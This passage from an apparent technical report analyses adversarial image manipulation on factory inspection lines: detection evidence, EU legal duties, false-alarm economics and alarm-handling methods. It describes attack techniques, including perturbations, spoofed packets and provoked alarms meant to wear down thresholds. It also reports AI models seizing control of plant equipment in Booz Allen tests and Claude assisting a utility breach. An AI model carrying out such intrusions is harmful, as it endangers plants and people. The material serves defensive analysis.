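The paper's own system is a poor source of keys, so a factory that adopted the design would need a different one. Its chip fingerprint has eight bits per reading, which gives at most 256 values, and an attacker could try them all almost at once. Its random number generator always starts from the same published value, so its output is predictable, yet the paper lists the generator as a means of secure key generation.

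### Records from the machine and the network

Readings from accelerometers, temperature sensors and network equipment can confirm or contradict an explanation based on the image. Suppose an accelerometer shows strong shaking during 2% of all frames, and 18 of 20 flagged images fall within those periods. If the flags were unrelated to the shaking, we would expect fewer than one to fall there, so the two are almost certainly connected. The usual reason is that the manipulation detector reacts to blur, but an attacker who can read the accelerometer could also wait until the machine shakes to manipulate images.

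Such comparisons need accurate clocks. On a line that takes ten images a second, timestamps must agree to within about 50 milliseconds to match a reading to the right frame. Predicting the smear in one exposure requires much better timing, to within about a millisecond for a 50 Hz vibration.

Temperature records can help explain extra noise and new hot pixels. If the noise doubles while the camera's temperature, gain and exposure stay the same, an engineer has to look for another cause, such as interference or a software change.

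Network counters might expose the stripe attack. A stop sign of 135 rows fills about 30 packets in the test car's format. If the genuine packets still arrive after the false ones, the receiver should count about 30 duplicates in one frame, with no resend requests to explain them. This is a prediction, because the passive checks that Peri and Wool tried didn't include duplicates. An attacker who blocks the genuine packets would avoid this check.

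All these records are useful only if the attacker can't rewrite them. An attacker who controls the inspection computer can edit the logs stored there, including the packet counts. Copying each log entry to another machine as it is written makes this harder. The network switch also keeps its own counters, which can be compared with the computer's packet counts.

### Adding measurements from the computer

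To be useful as evidence, readings from the computer that runs the model would have to reveal something about the image. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust tested whether they do at the German Aerospace Center. Their model marks ships in satellite photographs and runs on a type of small computer also suited to drones and machines.

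The measurements for each image fall into three groups: pixel statistics, such as texture and fine detail; the model's output probabilities and running time; and the computer's temperature, power use, memory and processor load. A separate classifier was trained for each kind of alteration, using 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered images. The table gives AUROC for some of these tests.

| Alteration | Pixel statistics | Model output and timing | Computer hardware |
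|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.489 |
| One-step gradient attack, ε = 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| Heavy salt-and-pepper noise | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.501 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.492 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 1.000 | 0.568 | 0.484 |

The hardware readings were no better than guessing. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that this was partly because the measuring tool covers the whole computer, including every background task. They cite an earlier study that detected attacks with up to 99.25% accuracy by counting how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, and another that found no reliable pattern in processor counters. More precise measurements might work, but temperature and power use don't look useful for this purpose.

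The perfect scores for pixel statistics don't show that these statistics can tell an attack from a fault, because the study counts random noise and blur as attacks. Its classifiers learned only to separate clean images from altered ones. The model's output doesn't obviously help either, since salt-and-pepper noise and PGD gave almost the same AUROC. A classifier that combines several measurements could still be worthwhile in a factory, but someone would have to train it on faults labeled separately from attacks.

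### What EU law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230, text on EUR-Lex) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting these requirements, which must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The same protection applies to hardware that transmits signals or data relevant to accessing critical software.

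Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation doesn't prescribe MACs or any other technique, and it doesn't require a machine to work out whether corruption was deliberate.

The rules require a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration. A similar requirement covers the relevant hardware. Control systems must also log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload so that the manufacturer can show compliance if an authority asks.

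Most of these duties may not apply to an inspection camera that only sorts good parts from bad ones, because they apply only where the corresponding hazard to people exists. The duties clearly cover a camera that stops a press when someone reaches into it. Even then, the required records are of interventions in software, configuration and certain hardware, so they would include a doctored inspection job loaded onto a smart camera, but not necessarily a perturbation added to one frame on the network.

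The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In January 2026, CECIMO asked for the rules on corruption to start later (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*). An amendment in July 2026 did not change the general start date, as a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. The amendment provides for new requirements on high-risk AI systems, which are to apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running list of changes kept by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Machines lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale under the old rules.

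CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) says the supporting standard, EN 50742, covers the requirements on corruption, withstanding outside influences and keeping logs. The standard is late, and IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft was in its closing vote and not yet published. The draft requires readable logs with instructions for interpreting them. It accepts physical evidence, such as a broken seal, where digital recording isn't reasonably possible.

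Machine builders shouldn't substitute an ordinary checksum for a digital signature, although the consultancy's summary lists both as cryptographic ways to detect manipulated data.

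## What false alarms cost on a production line

A line that photographs two parts a second for 20 hours a day produces 144,000 images a day, so even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. At the 0.4% rate that Yousefi and Debroy measured without noise, the line would get 576 false alarms a day. At the 30.1% they measured with noise, it would get about 43,300, or one every 1.7 seconds. To get only one a day, it would need a rate of about 7 in a million.

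Those two rates come from the features of small everyday photographs, so they are only examples here, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

### How few alarms are real

If an attacker manipulates one image in a million, this line gets about one manipulated image a week. A detector that catches 94.5% of manipulated images raises about one real alarm a week and about 4,200 false ones.

Yousefi and Debroy's own results look far better. In their noise-free test, 99.6% of flagged samples were attacks, but that is because about half of all samples were attacks. The same detector would be just as good on the production line, where attacks are much rarer.

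The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the rarity of attacks. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if someone has manipulated the image, divided by the chance of seeing it if nobody has. For an alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.945 / 0.004 = 236

Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

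An alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:1,000,000 to 236:1,000,000, or about 1:4,200. With noise, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate was only 0.958 / 0.301, or 3.2, so an alarm from a noisy camera is very weak evidence of an attack. Falcon detected 90% of one type of attack on everyday photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its ratio is therefore 18, and it would raise 7,200 false alarms a day on this line.

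### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a flagged image is an attack, M the cost of missing an attack and F the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if

pM > (1 − p)F

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)M gives

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of attack after the alarm. By Bayes' rule, that is the likelihood ratio divided by the odds against attack before the alarm, so the rule becomes

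likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (odds against attack)

A plant needs its own costs to use the rule. The figures here are invented, but a plant could work out real ones in the same way. A manual recheck costs 20 euros, for half an hour of a technician's time. A ten-minute line stop costs 5,000 euros, because the line loses 1,200 parts worth a little over 4 euros each. A missed attack costs 200,000 euros, because the plant has to recheck a batch of 10,000 parts at 20 euros each.

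Counting the loss of a whole batch as the cost of one missed attack is reasonable, because a plant that later discovers the attack won't know which other images to trust. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, makes this point about industrial intrusions in general. Doubtful inspection records can leave a manufacturer with working machines and a warehouse full of goods that no customer will accept. The true cost could also be far above 200,000 euros if a cracked part injures someone.

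At odds of a million to one against attack, the rule gives these thresholds:

- A 20-euro recheck needs a likelihood ratio of about 100.
- A 5,000-euro line stop needs about 25,000.

The noise-free detector's ratio of 236 is high enough to justify a recheck but far too low to justify stopping the line. The daily costs support the same conclusion. Rechecking 576 parts costs about 11,500 euros a day, and catching an average of 0.136 manipulated images saves about 27,200 euros. With noise, the rechecks would cost about 867,000 euros a day, while the savings would stay about the same. Stopping the line for every alarm would be impossible even without noise, because 576 ten-minute stops a day would take 96 hours.

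The rule assumes that the response always works. If a recheck catches only half of the attacks that it examines, the required ratio doubles.

Even the worthwhile option looks impractical, because 576 rechecks at half an hour each would keep more than 14 technicians busy for the whole 20 hours. Few managers would agree to that for one real alarm a week, and they would be right to look for a cheaper first step.

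### Cheap responses first

A line can respond to an alarm in several ways, and the cheaper responses take much less evidence to justify. The table adds two more invented costs. Saving the raw frame with its logs costs a cent, and photographing the part again costs about 4 euros because it uses up one part's slot on the line.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
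| Save the frame and logs | €0.01 | 0.05 |
| Photograph the part again | €4 | 20 |
| Divert the part for a manual recheck | €20 | 100 |
| Stop the line | €5,000 | 25,000 |

A required ratio below 1 means the response is worthwhile even for an image that looks slightly less suspicious than average. At these odds, the plant might as well save every frame if it has the storage.

The cheap steps also reduce the number of expensive ones. Suppose a second photograph clears 95% of the false alarms, because the fault was a lost packet or a burst of noise that doesn't recur. The 576 retakes cost about 2,300 euros, and the 29 remaining rechecks cost about 580. Together, that is a quarter of the cost of sending every alarm to a technician.

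Retaking an image can defeat an attack without identifying it. If the attacker altered only the first image and the line acts on the result from the second, a cracked part still fails inspection. An attacker who alters both images has to evade the detector twice.

The ratios from the two photographs can be multiplied only if the causes of their false alarms are independent. In that case, two alarms with a ratio of 236 each would give about 56,000, enough to stop the line. But if a shaking camera blurred the first image, it will probably blur the second, and the detector will probably flag that one too. The second alarm then has a ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing. A second test adds more if it depends on something else, such as a message authentication code or an inspection of the part itself.

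A single alarm from an image detector can rarely justify a stop. The detector's detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate can't exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. For that ratio to reach 25,000, the false-alarm rate must be 0.004% or lower. By the rule of three used earlier, showing this with 95% confidence takes 75,000 unmanipulated images without an alarm. The example line produces that many in about ten and a half hours, so the test is easy to run on clean images. Passing it would be much harder with a worn bearing or a hot sensor.

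### False calls the line already has

Inspection models already reject some good parts, and engineers call these errors false calls. A manipulation detector's alarms add to the recheck work that false calls create.

Baitieva and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel, point out that missing a defective part costs much more than rejecting a good one. They therefore also report the share of good parts that a model passes when its threshold lets 2% of bad parts through, a measure used in industry. The table gives some of their results for VAD, a dataset of one product with more than 20 types of real defect. The last column applies them to the example line, assuming that nearly all its parts are good.

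| Detector | AUROC | Good parts passed | False calls a day on the example line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | 0.876 | 27.6% | 104,000 |
| RD4AD | 0.847 | 20.1% | 115,000 |
| PatchCore | 0.880 | 16.5% | 120,000 |
| SimpleNet | 0.697 | 5.3% | 136,000 |
| DRAEM | 0.577 | 1.8% | 141,000 |

PatchCore has the highest AUROC, but MMR would save more work. Detectors did better on other datasets, but even in the best result, the CSFlow detector on the MPDD dataset would wrongly reject 17% of good parts, or almost 25,000 a day here. These are benchmark results on images shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, so a system tuned for one product should do better. A factory could not run a line with 100,000 false calls a day, so it would have to accept more missed defects, improve the model or check the parts in some other way.

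Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, describe the same preference at Bosch, where human operators recheck some of the models' decisions. They regard rechecking a suspicious product as better than delivering a defective one, and they score models by

F₂ = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

in an equivalent form of their formula. TP is the number of defects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false calls, so a missed defect weighs as much as four false calls.

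Models with the same score can have very different costs. A classifier trained on ultrasound images of electronic packages scored 0.82. The dataset has 32 defective and 231 good images. On that many images, a model could score 0.82 by finding every defect and making 35 false calls, or by missing seven defects and making no false calls. These results score about the same because the score weights a miss four times as heavily as a false call. On the example line, where a miss costs 200,000 euros and a false call costs 20, the first model's errors would cost 700 euros and the second's 1.4 million.

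If a recheck station already has an operator who needs ten seconds per part, sending one more part there after a manipulation alarm costs about 11 cents at 40 euros an hour, much less than calling out a technician. The station also gives some protection against an attacker who makes good parts fail, since the operator will see that they are good. Parts that the model wrongly accepts never reach the station, so alarms on accepted parts matter most.

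### How many alarms a person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with excessive alarms for decades, and two documents set out what they learned. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. Both treat an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two in ten minutes and defines an alarm flood as more than ten in the same period.

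The example line has 120 ten-minute periods a day and takes 1,200 images in each.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms in ten minutes | Compared with the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 1 | Acceptable |
| 0.17% | 2 | The most an operator can manage |
| 0.4% | 4.8 | Too many |
| 0.83% | 10 | The edge of a flood |
| 5% | 60 | A constant flood |
| 30.1% | 361 | A constant flood |

At the 5% false-alarm rate that researchers often use to compare detectors, this line would therefore be in a constant state of emergency. The limits also apply to all of an operator's alarms combined, and an operator who already deals with jams, low air pressure and open guards can handle few more. If manipulation alarms may make up a tenth of the acceptable total, their false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.008%.

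These limits were developed for control rooms, where an alarm may call for several minutes of thought. An operator who only has to glance at a part could manage more. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, so a saved frame or an automatic retake, which requires nothing from the operator, shouldn't sound one. With saved frames and automatic retakes in place, the operator of the example line would hear about 29 alarms a day instead of 576.

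People respond less to alarms that are usually false. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Those alarms were true far more often than one time in 4,200, so the pattern probably wouldn't hold exactly at that rate, but an operator is still unlikely to pay careful attention to every alarm.

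If the operator properly checks only one alarm in ten, a detector that catches 94.5% of attacks leads to action on about 9.5% of them. A detector with half that detection rate and a tenth of the alarms would lead to action on about 47% of attacks if the operator trusted it enough to check every alarm properly.

### One loose cable, thousands of alarms

Faults in the image chain tend to last, so false alarms can cluster instead of being spread evenly over the day as in the arithmetic so far. If a loose cable or a shaking mount raises the false-alarm rate to 30.1% for an hour, the line gets about 2,170 alarms from one cause. An average of 576 a day could mean 20 on each of four days, which an operator could manage, and 2,800 on the fifth, which would be too many to handle.

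Counting episodes makes more sense than counting single alarms, because a technician who tightens a loose connector has fixed one problem, however many images it spoiled.

Starting a new episode whenever a long enough gap separates two alarms fails if isolated alarms are frequent. At 576 a day, they arrive about every two minutes, so requiring a ten-minute gap would merge the day's alarms into about five episodes and hide any real attack inside one of them.

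A running sum works better because it reacts to the rate of alarms. Engineers call this kind of test a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each image, the software calculates

S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.1)

where x is 1 if the detector flagged the image and 0 if it didn't. Each alarm therefore adds 0.9 and each quiet image subtracts 0.1, but the sum never falls below zero. An episode begins when S reaches 3.

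After a single alarm, the sum returns to zero within nine quiet images, or four and a half seconds. If the detector flags the first, third, fourth and seventh of seven images, the sum runs through 0.9, 0.8, 1.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 3.3, and an episode begins. At a steady false-alarm rate of 0.4%, four alarms so close together should occur by chance about once a year. At a false-alarm rate of 30.1%, the sum grows by an average of 0.2 per image and reaches 3 in about ten seconds.

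The subtracted amount must be between the normal alarm rate and the rate the plant wants to detect. A smaller amount would reveal milder faults, but the effect of isolated alarms would last longer.

The sum also needs an upper limit. Without one, an hour at 30.1% would raise it to about 1,450, and it would take two more hours to return to zero after someone fixed the cable. With a limit of 10, it would return to zero in about a minute.

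When an episode begins, the software can send one message with the start time, the camera and a few sample frames, and attach later alarms to that message. A technician should then check the packet counters and the camera mount before anyone calls the security team.

During an episode, the detector is nearly useless against attacks because each alarm has a ratio of only about 3. Manually rechecking all 7,200 parts from an hour-long episode would cost 144,000 euros. If one image in a million is manipulated, the expected loss from attacks in that hour is only 1,440 euros. The risk of attack alone doesn't justify the recheck, but blurred images may, because the inspection model is also more likely to miss ordinary defects in them.

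Attacks may also cluster. An average of one manipulated image in a million could mean 144 images on a single day every 1,000 days. That day, the detector would raise about 136 true alarms on top of the usual 576 false ones. If the false alarms are independent, their daily number typically varies by only about 24, so the increase would be obvious even if no single alarm was convincing. Nobody would notice it on a line where faults in cables and bearings make the daily number jump between 20 and 2,800, so fixing these ordinary faults also makes attacks easier to detect.

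### Alarms that an attacker wants

The cost rule assumes false alarms are accidental, but an attacker may cause them on purpose. If every alarm stops the line for ten minutes, 120 suspicious images can stop production for a whole 20-hour day. This is much easier than getting a cracked part accepted. The attacker doesn't need to know the inspection model or hide the change, because the attacker wants the detector to notice it.

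A patient attacker could provoke a few dozen alarms every shift until the staff raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and only then manipulate the images that matter. The earlier alarms would look like the result of a badly tuned detector, and the attacker could provoke them without network access by loosening a camera.

A plant can make it less rewarding for an attacker to trigger false alarms, whether to stop the line or to get staff to loosen the alarm threshold. An automatic stop should require evidence that is harder to produce than an odd-looking image, such as a defect that a person has confirmed on a part the model accepted. If alarms become intolerable, staff can silence the messages while the software keeps recording scores and saving frames. A second person should approve any change to the threshold, and the log should show who asked for it and why. An unexplained rise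 in alarms shortly before such a request is worth checking.

These precautions cost little, but an attacker can still exploit how the line responds to alarms. The attacker can trigger alarms on purpose if the line reacts strongly to them, or carry on despite them if it hardly reacts. Cheap responses reduce the problem, because a provoked retake costs the plant 4 euros instead of 5,000.

### How likely an attack is

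The prior probability of attack matters as much as the detector, but nobody knows it. The required likelihood ratio is proportional to the odds against attack, so if the estimate of those odds is off by a factor of 100, the required ratio will be too.

| Manipulated images | Ratio needed for a €20 recheck | Ratio needed for a €5,000 stop | Alarms per real one at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 250 | 43 |
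| 1 in a million | 100 | 25,000 | 4,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 2.5 million | 420,000 |

A manager can reverse the calculation to find how common attacks must be to justify a response. With a ratio of 236, a 20-euro recheck is worthwhile if attackers manipulate more than one image in about 2.4 million, which on this line is one every 16 days. Most plants would surely expect far fewer manipulated images, since there is no known confirmed case of an adversarial image on a working production line.

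Public counts of industrial cyberattacks give only a rough idea of the risk. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall, which counted 57 attacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. OT stands for operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls machines. One attack can affect many sites. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyberattacks physically disrupted 412 sites in 2023 and 1,015 in 2024. Neither source's count would include an undetected intruder who got a few cracked parts accepted.

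A plant can estimate the probability by breaking it into parts. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone tries to sabotage the plant over its network, a 10% chance that the attempt reaches the cameras, and a 1% chance that the intruder then manipulates images. If such an intruder alters 1,000 images, the expected number of altered images is 0.01 a year out of 52.6 million, or about one in five billion. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that one in a million is a generous assumption for an ordinary factory.

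Recent evidence suggests the second of those chances is rising. On 6 October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of tests in which AI models attacked an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, as well as SCADA, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. The staff gave the models the boundaries of the network sections but no code or engineering documents.

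The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In a third, a model first edited the wrong version of the operator display, with no visible effect. It then looked up the live sessions, found the version in use and took over the control-room screen. The SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified.

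The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models reduced the time and expertise needed. Firewalls and separate network zones slowed them down, and in one run a local setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely, but they often found another way.

Booz Allen's tests have clear limits. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that people had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the test plant itself, calls the results preliminary, and hasn't named the two models. Eurasia Review notes that nobody has yet replicated the work independently. Published accounts describe controllers, screens and a robotic arm, not inspection cameras.

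For the example plant, the tests are mainly relevant to how easily an intruder could reach the cameras. If AI raised the chance of that from 10% to 50%, the estimated share of manipulated images would rise from one in five billion to one in a billion. A likelihood ratio of 100,000 would then be needed to justify a 20-euro recheck, and more than 500 to justify an 11-cent look at an existing recheck station. The detector's ratio of 236 would justify only saving the frame, which requires 50.

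AI could also affect the other probabilities in the estimate. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers have seldom had the years it takes to learn how a plant works, and that this barrier is starting to fall. In its example, an attacker looking for data to steal breached the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, using Anthropic's model Claude for much of the work. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as valuable. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, but the case shows how someone with no plan to attack machinery could end up trying.

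But easier access could make subtle image manipulation less attractive, because an intruder who controls the SCADA gateway can change the process itself. They might also hide the manipulation detector's alarms from the operator.

The prior also changes from day to day. It is higher in a plant with one of the unpatched Cognex cameras on a shared network, and higher still in the hours after a security team finds an unknown login on the inspection computer. Suppose such a discovery raises the estimate for that shift to one manipulated image in 10,000. A 20-euro recheck then needs a ratio of only 1, so every alarm justifies one. A line stop needs a ratio of 250, slightly more than the detector's 236. The saved frames and scores from earlier shifts are then also worth examining, because they may show when the manipulation began.
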